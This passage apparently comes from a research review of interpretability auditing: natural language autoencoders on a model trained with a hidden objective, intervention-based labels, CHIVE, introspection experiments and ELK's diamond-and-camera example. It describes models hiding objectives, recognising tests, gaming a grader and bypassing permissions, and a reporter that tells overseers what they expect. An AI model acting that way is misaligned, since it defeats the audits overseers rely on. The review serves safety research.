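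The made-up documents weren't in the NLA's training text, but the team built the NLA from the secret-keeping model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the study. The team regards the result as drawing out knowledge the model already had. This isn't a flaw in the test, because an auditor could also build an NLA from the real model being audited. The result also contrasts with the activation oracles that rarely recovered a secret word when built from the model that was hiding it.

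The choice of layer is a bigger problem for auditors. The NLA worked with activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a representation of reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through, which the team used for its other tests of Claude models, often mentioned particular preferences but never the general idea of reward models. An auditor without the earlier research would have had no obvious reason to choose a layer near the middle.

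NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found. They mainly helped connect a behaviour to its cause. That is valuable, but the evidence comes from one model that researchers had given a hidden objective.

### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests the wrong thing, because the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from text that distinguishes it from others, even if that text doesn't correctly describe what the activation does. Suppose an explanation describes a state that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of those words may be all the reconstructor needs, in which case one could delete the part about softening bad news, or replace it with a false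 claim, and the score would hardly change. More generally, a false claim scores as well as a true one if its wording leads the reconstructor to produce the same activation.

Denamganaï's experiment supports this. He used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and scored texts by how closely the reconstructor's output matched the real activation. The NLA's own explanation scored higher than explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. He then had another model change a single claim in each explanation, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The original scored higher than the altered version only 60.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 47.1% to 72.8%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. Light rewording that kept the meaning changed the reconstruction error by 1.78 degrees on average, compared with 0.06 for a false claim.

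But Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's original explanation was true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from Anthropic's NLA for the same model were unsupported or contradicted. If "trademark" was already wrong, changing it to "copyright" replaced one falsehood with another, so there was no reason to expect the original to score better. The 60.2% may therefore understate how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones. His test also covers only claims about the conversation.

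Reconstruction can also fail to reward true information, as Lek and colleagues show with an example. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and an explanation correctly narrows this to east or west. East and west average to zero, as all four directions do, so a reconstructor that has to give a single answer has the same expected error with or without the explanation.

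Šekrst and Geld apply the same reasoning to evaluation awareness. The manipulations show that some state in the model differs between tests and real use, but not that the state is a belief about being tested. A state that represents how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would respond the same way. Realism edits are especially open to this objection because they make prompts less artificial by design. The objection applies somewhat less to steering, since the team derived the direction from a prompt that explicitly said the model was being tested, but it is uncertain whether an ordinary benchmark produces the same state.

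### The evidence from steering and training data

In some of their case studies, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supplement reconstruction with interventions on the target model. They edited an explanation and ran the original and edited text through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two reconstructions to the target model's activation and let the model continue. As with the activations fed to an oracle, they kept only the direction of the difference and rescaled its length, here to a strength they chose.

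In one case, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The explanation of the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The team changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the reconstructions from the two versions. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded about half the time. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect on Opus.

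This could just mean that steering with the word "mouse" makes the model more likely to write "mouse". In another case, which addresses that worry, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. The team edited the explanations to describe a penalty instead of a reward, and steering with the difference produced odd answers more often than steering with a random direction. However, the original behaviour was fragile and apparently doesn't occur on the public version of the model.

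Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments show a causal link to the model's choice, but point out that the steering direction carries the content of the edit, so the model may simply respond as if the prompt had mentioned a penalty. Their objection seems right. The experiments show that the reconstructor can turn a sentence into an effective change to the model, which is weaker evidence that the verbalizer's original sentence was accurate.

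The training-data evidence is harder to dismiss. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the model replied in Russian to a distressed message that mentioned vodka. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned the right language well before the model used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The team suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

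Here the explanations led to a prediction about something outside the model, and the reconstruction score could not have made that prediction true. But this is one success that the team chose to describe, and a full assessment would also count the explanations that did not lead to a discovery. The discovery is stronger evidence of where the behaviour came from than of the model having "believed" the user was Russian.

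Šekrst and Geld's most practical objection is that this kind of confirmation is hardest to get when auditors most need it. Auditors can find a faulty training set, but a real model with a hidden objective doesn't come with a record of that objective. Šekrst and Geld propose that NLAs report what identifies a state separately from what the state supposedly does, and that auditors treat claims about what it does as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them.

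How much the objection matters for evaluation awareness depends on how the measure is used. A developer who wants more realistic tests can benefit from it even if it only detects artificial prompts. Claiming that a model knew it was being tested and did not say so requires more evidence. Researchers could look for cases where the two explanations predict different results, such as a real student pasting in an exam question. The prompt looks like a benchmark, but nobody is testing the model, so a measure of belief should be lower than a measure of format. Researchers would also need to show that changing the supposed belief affects the model's behavior in ways that changing the format does not.

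## Experiments on the model as a source of labels

Researchers can also get labels by changing a model's prompt or activations, running it again and recording what it does. These labels don't rely on the model's account of itself. They also show what made the model behave as it did, which most of the labels described so far don't.

### What observation leaves open

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about models by the evidence they require, following a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its example is refusal. Suppose researchers record the activations at one layer of a model on many prompts, note which prompts the model refuses, and fit a probe that predicts refusal well. This supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but it doesn't show that the layer helps to produce the refusal,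 because an earlier layer might represent something else that affects both the recorded activations and the refusal.

To find out whether the layer matters, researchers have to change the activation themselves. The two kinds of evidence concern different probabilities:

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\text{refusal} \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$$

The expression on the left is the probability of refusal on prompts that happen to produce the activation h. The one on the right is the probability of refusal when researchers set the activation to h̃ and let the rest of the network run as usual. If setting it changes how often the model refuses, they can conclude that intervening at this layer affects refusal on the prompts tested, but not that they have found the only mechanism for refusal or that the intervention will work against a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around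 the model's safeguards).

Some claims concern a single case. For example, an auditor might ask what change to a model's activations would have made it refuse a harmful request it complied with. Joshi and colleagues regard such claims as largely unverifiable without controlled experiments. Researchers can at least rerun the prompt with a proposed change to see whether the model refuses, but extending the result to other prompts requires an account of how the network works.

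By this standard, a description of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature supports only a claim about association, even if it correctly predicts which texts activate the feature. Interventions can also separate only the factors that researchers vary separately. If every edit to a prompt changes both its topic and its sentiment, researchers can't tell from the results which change mattered.

### Swapping part of a computation

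*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses interventions to test tools meant to locate a particular variable inside a network. One of its tasks is two-digit addition. The hypothesis is that the model adds the way children are taught at school, and that some part of its activations stores whether to carry a one.

The researchers run the model on 17 + 25, where the units add to 12 and the carry is 1, and on 30 + 47, where the units add to 7 and the carry is 0. They then run it on 17 + 25 again, but replace the part of the activation that supposedly stores the carry with its value from 30 + 47. If the hypothesis is right and the tool has found the right part, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42.

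The label here is 32. It comes from working through the hypothesised algorithm with the carry changed, so nobody has to judge what the model represents. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps with the predicted result:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,c) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[N_{c \to b} = H_{c \to b}\big]$$

Each pair in D consists of a base input b, such as 17 + 25, and an input c that supplies the replacement. N is the network's output after the swap, H is the output the algorithm predicts, and the bracket equals 1 if N and H match and 0 otherwise.

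A well-chosen pair of inputs can also show which of two variables part of an activation stores. Suppose the right answer to one multiple-choice question is the fourth option, labelled D, and the right answer to another is the second option, labelled K. Researchers copy part of the activation from the second question into the model's run on the first. The model should reply B, the label of the second option in the first question, if that part stores the answer's position, and K if it stores the label.

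The most successful method overall was distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method that adjusts a set of directions in the activation until swapping values along them has the predicted effect on training pairs. Mueller and colleagues compared it with selecting from existing SAE features or from neurons, which here means the individual numbers in an activation. On school science questions, DAS located the position of the answer with 76% accuracy in Gemma 2 2B and 74% in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged across layers. Selecting neurons gave 63% and 69%, and selecting SAE features gave 54% and 55%.

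In *AXBENCH*'s comparison of concept detectors, much of the SAEs' poor performance seemed to come from inaccurate descriptions of their features. Inaccurate descriptions can't explain this result, because the selection procedure chose features using labelled swaps and ignored their descriptions. The features themselves were no better than neurons as units for these variables.

DAS's advantage is less consistent than the averages suggest. At the best layer for the answer's label in Gemma, neurons reached 99% and DAS 94%. On the carry, all the methods averaged between 31% and 33% in Gemma, while in Llama DAS averaged 54% and reached 65% at its best layer. A low score on the carry could mean either that the method missed the variable or that the model doesn't add by carrying, because each swap tests the algorithm and the location together. The benchmark leaves out examples that the model gets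 wrong, so it doesn't test whether these methods can explain mistakes.

### Training models to explain themselves

Experiments like these also produce training data, because each one pairs a question with a measured answer. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to answer such questions about a target model. They tested whether a copy of the target explains it better than a different model does.

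The researchers used three kinds of training pair. The first pairs an SAE feature with a description of the texts that activate it, taken from Neuronpedia, a public website. These labels are observational, while the other two kinds come from interventions. In activation patching, the researchers ran the target model on a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. In input ablation, they added a hint such as "The answer is B" to a multiple-choice question and recorded the target's answers with and without the hint.

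The table shows how often each explainer gave exactly the right result for the two kinds of intervention, including the new answer if there was one.

| Target model | Question | Explained by a trained copy of itself | Explained by the other trained model | Explained by itself without training |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | Effect of patching | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Effect of patching | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
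| Qwen3-8B | Effect of removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Effect of removing a hint | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

Training made a large difference, and each model explained itself better than the other model did. The same was true of feature descriptions. A language model rated how closely each explainer's description matched the Neuronpedia label. On features of Llama 3.1 8B, the trained copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100, Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 74.1 at best. The copy also needed fewer examples, reaching 71% of its final score with 0.8% of the training features, compared with 35% for Qwen.

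Li and colleagues attribute this advantage to "privileged access", meaning that a model can use its own internals in a way other models can't. Some of their results suggest a less striking explanation, that an explainer has less to learn about reading the target's activations when its own are similar. Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with the same architecture, described the features of Llama 3.1 8B as well as the copy did, with a score of 77.0. When the target was Gemma 2 9B, the version trained to follow instructions scored 57.1 and the copy of the target scored 43.5. Across the explainers for Llama 3.1 8B, performance generally rose with the similarity between their activations and the target's.

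The patching experiments also included a version in which the explainer didn't receive the replacement activation. Qwen's score fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, still above the 54.1% Llama reached with the activation, so most of Qwen's lead can't come from reading that activation. A copy of the target shares its knowledge and habits, so it may predict the target's answer partly by working out its own. This could help even more with hints, where a copy of Qwen that ignores the hint will probably give the answer Qwen would have given without it.

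The labels are not equally reliable. Patching experiments measure what the model did, but the feature descriptions came from another language model and were often wrong. For example, one feature that responds to phrases such as "rather than" had a label about computational processes, while the trained explainer correctly described it as marking contrasts. When Li and colleagues examined 100 of the explainer's lowest-scoring descriptions, they traced about 44% of the failures to poor labels and about 27% to clear mistakes by the explainer.

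### Finding unexpected behaviour and its causes

Capital cities and planted hints are narrow subjects. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to collect labels for behaviour that nobody had planted.

CHIVE starts with a set of prompts. In the main tests, these were 4,714 conversations, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, looks for an unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them, and writes a yes/no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response. The question stays the same for the rest of the investigation, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers it for every response. The share of "yes" answers is the rate of the behaviour.

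Opus next tries to find the cause. It makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, collects 30 new responses after each, and compares the rate with the original. Finally, it writes an explanation, and a judge scores how well the experiments support it. One investigation costs about $1.90 in Claude model fees.

The behaviours vary. One model replaced a user's data with a sine wave when it converted code to MATLAB. Another turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because of the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the investigator changed this to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

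Karvonen and colleagues use measured outcomes as labels for their tests instead of the written explanations, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed it by at most 15. Edits with effects in between are not used. This gap makes chance less likely to produce a wrong label. If a behaviour occurs half the time, the difference between two sets of 30 responses has a standard error of about 13 points, so an edit with no effect will almost never appear to change the rate by 50 points.

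The false claims are also plausible, because they come from edits that the investigator thought worth trying. A predictor can't identify them just by rejecting silly suggestions.

Before using the claims, the team removed those with only a vague pattern behind them, those based on edits that changed several things at once, and those that a second attempt didn't reproduce. They wanted to exclude behaviour such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after trivial changes in wording. For Gemma 3 27B, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained. The filters make the labels cleaner but also favour behaviours with simple causes.

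### The random-number example

In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script that contained this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` gives a number from 0 up to but not including 1. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, the function multiplies this by 10 and rounds down, which gives a whole number from 0 to 9. It then adds 2, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma's answer was between 2 and 9. This kind of mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses, often after correct work on each step.

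The investigator suspected the parameter names, since "max" and "min" suggest the ends of a range. It tried other names and tested some rival explanations.

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---:|
| None | 87% |
| Rename `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Rename only `max` to `a` | 17% |
| Rename only `min` to `offset` | 7% |
| Rename them to `multiplier` and `offset` | 10% |
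| Rename them to `range` and `offset` | 20% |
| Rename them to `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |

Neutral names almost eliminate the error, while "upper" and "lower", which also suggest a range, preserve much of it. Changing one of the two names reduces the error nearly as much as changing both, so the error seems to depend on the pair. The rest of the script has little effect.

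Renaming the parameters to `a` and `b` changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim that this edit matters is labelled true. Removing the rest of the script and adding the comment each changed it by less than 15 points, so the claim that either edit matters is labelled false. Asking for bugs lowered the rate by about 43 points, an intermediate change that can't be used for either label. The investigator's report lists as refuted the idea that Gemma noticed the bug and avoided mentioning it, even though asking for bugs halved the error. The measured rates are reliable, but they don't establish that conclusion, though it may be right.

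These experiments show what in the prompt caused the mistake, but finding out how the network got from the names to the wrong range would take interventions on its activations.

### Tools compared with the transcript

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools: activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, received the conversation, a description of the behaviour and its original rate, and a proposed edit. It estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the transcript-only baseline, it had only this information. In the other conditions, it could also use one tool up to five times before answering. With an oracle, it chose a stretch of the conversation and asked a question about the activations there. With an NLA or an SAE, it chose up to 32 tokens at a time and received descriptions of their activations.

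The table gives each predictor's AUROC for telling true claims about Gemma 3 27B from false ones.

| What the predictor had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved on the transcript for any predictor, and Gemini did much worse with the NLA. The tools also didn't help when the target was Qwen3-8B. Changing the number of tool calls or tokens made little difference. On short conversations, the team gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token, in case it had been choosing the wrong ones, but that didn't help either. They even had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool.

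Karvonen led the development of activation oracles, and his three co-authors had all worked on both oracles and NLAs, so the team had good reason to want the tools to work. This makes it less likely that the result comes from a careless or hostile test.

### Why the tools didn't help

The predictors did use the tools' output, and it sometimes helped. For example, Gemma had wrongly described the expression `*&a5`, in decompiled code, as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. From the transcript alone, Opus attributed this explanation to the surrounding code. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned preventing optimisation but never mentioned decompilers. With these descriptions, Opus concluded that Gemma had memorised the association and would make the same mistake without the surrounding code, which was correct.

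In another case, the NLA misled Opus. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers on Twitch set, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool described in the prompt. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers. Opus therefore predicted that changing the default would make no difference, but the change eliminated the behaviour.

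The tools' descriptions usually covered both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but they rarely connected the two. Karvonen and colleagues found an NLA description that stated the causal link for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker hints were more common, with at least one appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But the hints mostly repeated what was visible in the conversation, and adding them to the transcript-only predictions raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

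The lack of a stated link seems to have made the predictors more sceptical. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on claims where the edit mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on claims where it didn't, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

This also helps explain why the same kinds of tool had done well on models with implanted secrets. When a model is hiding the word "moon", an auditor can look for a concept in the activations that doesn't appear in the conversation. In the random-number example, the cause is a pair of names visible in the prompt, and the auditor has to work out that they matter more than everything else there. Gains on implanted traits therefore don't show that a tool can explain ordinary behaviour.

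The activations might not contain the missing link, in which case explaining causes would require studying the network's weights or connections. Or they might contain it, and better tools could find it. The test can't distinguish between these possibilities. The team also allowed the predictors to read activations but not change them, so the test doesn't cover every way of using a model's internals. A predictor that could change activations could come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The best achievable score is also unknown, since some outcomes may be unpredictable without running the experiment.

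Karvonen and colleagues also considered whether the tools are better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between them. They took four case studies from the work that introduced NLAs, including the discovery of training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers. They described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 without mentioning the cause and asked for five guesses. In every case, each model included the correct cause in its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Both models predate the NLA work, so they couldn't have remembered the answers. However, the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have influenced the details they included. The result makes the NLA's suggestions look less surprising, but choosing the right guess still required evidence.

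### Claims about belief and claims about cause

Anyone who can run the target model can answer this test's questions without an interpretability tool, by checking whether an edit changes the model's behaviour. The test stands in for questions that researchers can't answer this way. In a post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues discuss how closely the test resembles those questions, referring to the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models.

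The behaviours in CHIVE are mostly simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story, whereas system cards discuss more sophisticated behaviour, such as a model writing code to fool the program grading it. The model may represent a plan like that more distinctly than it represents the influence of a parameter name, so the tools may be better at detecting it. Nobody has shown this, though, and the tools' failure on simple cases is not encouraging for harder ones.

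System cards also tend to make claims about what a model believed, and one of the post's examples is that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". A tool might correctly detect such a belief even if it can't predict the effect of an edit, so the results don't refute such claims. But this one reassures readers only if they take it to mean that the model wouldn't have bypassed the permissions had it thought this was wrong. That is a causal claim, and by the standard of Joshi and colleagues it needs an intervention. The timing of the reading can also matter, because researchers often read the activations after the model has acted, and a representation of having deceived someone may be very different from an intention to deceive.

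Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations. They also note that most case studies in system cards don't report what a reader could have inferred from the transcript alone. Adding this comparison would take little work, and without it nobody can tell how much the tool contributed.

Experiments can check a model's written reasoning in the same way. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and wrote in its reasoning that the show was a big hit. The show was first on the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. A dataset labelled from the written reasoning would have wrongly recorded the show's popularity as the cause.

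### Training on the outcomes

The outcomes were more useful as training data. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Each example gave the model one of its own conversations and a proposed edit, and trained it to predict whether the edit would change what it had done. To save money, the team measured each rate for these examples with 10 responses instead of 30. Qwen3.5-397B also carried out the investigations of itself, so its training data didn't depend on a stronger model.

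Both models improved substantially on behaviours that were not in the training data. They also improved on conversations from PETRI, a tool that uses one model to test another in simulated scenarios designed to reveal bad behaviour. On each of these sets, their AUROC was within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's score from reading the transcript.

The training also carried over to planted hints, though neither model had trained on any. In one test, users described a personal conflict and added their own opinion of who was to blame. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing the opinion would change its answer. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the answer did change and 9% of the cases where it didn't. It did less well on exam questions with a suggested answer, where the figures were 83% and 53%. Qwen3.5-397B predicted a change too rarely. It had almost no false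 positives, but it detected only 11% of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its answer, and 45% of the cases in which a suggested exam answer had.

Training the models to write full explanations was less successful. It helped Qwen3.5-397B, but not Qwen3-8B, recognise the influence of hints. When other models used the explanations to predict the effects of edits, the weaker ones did better than with the transcript alone, but the stronger ones did worse, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

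The models don't seem to use any special knowledge of themselves to make the yes/no predictions. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen, then repeated the experiment with claims about Llama. In both cases, the other model predicted the target's behaviour as well as the target did. Li and colleagues had found the opposite with the same pair of models. Karvonen's team suggest that a model's advantage in predicting itself may be fragile, or may appear only once the model has learned the target's general habits, which would take more data when the behaviours are so varied. A difference between the tasks could also matter. Li and colleagues asked for the target's new answer, which a copy of the target can produce by answering the question itself. In CHIVE, the model predicts only whether the rate of a behaviour would change, and a copy would learn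 little about that from answering the edited prompt once.

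## Why the speech-decoding method carries over only in part to artificial networks

Training a model to predict its own behaviour took tens of thousands of labelled examples, which researchers collected by running the model repeatedly. They can't do this with a patient like T12, who attempted only a few hundred training sentences each test day and whose signals drifted from one day to the next. In most practical ways, a language model is a much better subject for calibration than a person. But it is harder to get labels for what auditors most want to know, such as what the model believes or intends.

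### Full access and free reruns

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares measuring beliefs in models with measuring them in people. Researchers can see every activation at every layer of a model, as well as the weights that produced it. T15's 256 electrodes pick up only a tiny fraction of the neurons involved in his speech, along with noise. Running the same text through a model twice gives the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. The weights change only when the developer updates the model, so a probe doesn't need regular recalibration between updates.

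Researchers can also change part of an activation and see what happens to the output. The model starts each conversation in the same state, so they can ask it a question in a hundred different wordings without fatigue or memory of earlier answers affecting the results.

However, some standard ways of finding out what people believe don't work on models. An economist can ask someone for the probability x that a statement is true and pay them, in dollars, according to a formula called the Brier score:

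$$\text{payment} = \begin{cases} 1-(1-x)^2 & \text{if the statement is true} \\ 1-x^2 & \text{if it is false} \end{cases}$$

Someone who is 70% sure earns 79 cents on average by reporting 0.7, but only 70 cents by claiming to be certain, so honest reporting earns more. A model can't receive the money, and nobody knows whether it would care about money if it could. Herrmann and Levinstein also saw it as a disadvantage that models' behaviour was limited to producing text. This is less of a problem now that models work as agents, because an agent's actions can contradict what it writes.

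### Training models to report on themselves

When T15's decoder got a sentence wrong, he could correct it, and his correction was the best available evidence of what he had meant. A model's account of itself is much weaker evidence, for reasons given in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023). Language models learn from text in which people describe their pains and wishes, so a model can write "I want a glass of water" without wanting anything. Developers then train the model on human ratings, which may reward or discourage such statements.

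Perez and Long propose training models on many questions about themselves that researchers can already answer, in the hope that the models would learn to answer by drawing on their internal states. Lin and colleagues (2022) had already trained a model to say how likely it was to answer a question correctly. Researchers would then test the models on kinds of question left out of training. If a model did well, Perez and Long think its accuracy might also extend to questions that nobody can check, such as whether it has desires. They want to know whether AI systems deserve moral consideration, but an auditor who asks a model about hidden goals would also be assuming that accuracy extends in this way.

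Correct answers alone wouldn't show that the model had consulted its internal states, because it could answer some questions from what people have published about language models. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour, a different model trained on the same examples did just as well, so the improvement didn't require access to the first model's internals.

Perez and Long also suggest checking whether the model answers consistently in different contexts, whether it keeps to its answer when presented with evidence against it, and whether similar models agree. A model that had learned to deny having feelings might pass all of these checks. Researchers could also look for an internal state that plausibly causes the report, but this is circular if they want to use the report as a label for testing an interpretability tool. Perez and Long acknowledge that the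 training might also change the states it is supposed to reveal.

Self-reports can still be useful even if they are sometimes wrong. In a 2022 survey by Francken and colleagues, consciousness scientists had more confidence in people's reports of what they perceived than in behavioural or neural measures, although researchers know that people make introspective errors. To use a model's reports in the same way, researchers need to know how often the reports are right. For that, they need cases where they know something about the model's internal state before they ask.

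### Asking about a concept that researchers put there

One way to create such cases is to alter the model's activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several Claude models. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for the same prompt with other words. Lindsey then added the vector to the model's activations in a different conversation:

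$$v_{\text{bread}} = h_{\text{bread}} - \bar{h}_{\text{other}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}$$

Here h is the model's activation in the new conversation, h′ is the altered activation, and α sets the strength of the injection. In that conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about.

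A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, said that the model detected an injected thought, and then named the right concept. This order was required because a "bread" vector makes a model more likely to write "bread", and a model that had already written the word for no apparent reason could work out from its own text that something was wrong.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. A model with a false-alarm rate of 3% would have no false alarms in 100 such trials about 5% of the time, so the real rate could be a few per cent. In some failed trials, the model denied noticing anything but was clearly influenced by the concept. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it said that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm.

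The injections might have made the model more likely to say yes in general. To check this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and it didn't say yes more often. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought because this let it talk about the concept. Lindsey therefore told it that if it noticed nothing, it could talk about any concept. It still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

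The model did much worse when Lindsey didn't mention injections and only asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Only 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. This is a problem for auditors, who may not know what kind of state to ask about.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) extends the experiment to open models and 500 concepts. With several versions of the prompt, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B detected a moderate share of injections with no false alarms. But before post-training, the stage that turns a language model into an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, which has public versions from each stage of training, the ability first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse replies. Post-training can bias a model's reports about itself, as Perez and Long warn,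 but in these models it also produced the ability to distinguish injections from ordinary activity.

The detection rate also depends on the model's tendency to refuse. When the researchers removed a refusal-related direction from Gemma's activations, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. The injected vectors were as strong as before, so many of the earlier denials seem to have come from a learned tendency to answer no. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that a state is absent.

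Even after this change, Gemma both detected the injection and named the concept in only 24.1% of trials. The researchers traced detection and naming to largely separate mechanisms. Detection begins with features that respond to a disturbance in the activations and suppress the features that would otherwise produce a "no". Naming depends mostly on later layers, so a model can correctly detect an injection and still name the wrong concept.

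In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say the word. The model usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that word, the model often accepted it as intentional. Its answer depended on its earlier activations, as a report about intentions should, but the claim to have intended the word was false because Lindsey had written it.

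The labels in these experiments are very reliable because the researchers know what they injected. But they describe artificial changes to the model's activations, and Lindsey warns that it is unclear how the results apply in more natural conditions. A model that detects an injected "bread" vector 20% of the time could be better or worse at reporting a plan it formed on its own.

### The diamond and the camera

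Researchers calibrate interpretability tools on cases they can check but want to use them on cases they can't. In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why even perfect labels for the cases researchers can check may not be enough.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show if the system carries out a plan. People watch the predicted video and approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. But some plans would let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. To predict that video correctly, the predictor would have to represent the tampering in some way. The developers therefore train another part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as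 "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's activations, using scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into words. A "human simulator" uses the activations only to recover the plan and the video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that answer.

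| What happens | What the camera shows | What a person would answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a crude picture of a diamond | An obvious fake picture | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it after perfect camera tampering | A diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

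Only the first three kinds of scene can be in the training data, because people can't label the last one correctly. Let t(x) be the translator's answer for scene x, and let j(x) be the answer a person would give. The developers train a reporter r to reduce the average error

$$L(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(r(x_i),\, j(x_i)\big)$$

where ℓ measures how far an answer is from the label. If t and j agree on every training scene, then L(t) = L(j), however many scenes there are. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator has an advantage. For example, if the camera has fooled them in 50 out of 10,000 scenes, the direct translator appears to make 50 errors and the human simulator makes none.

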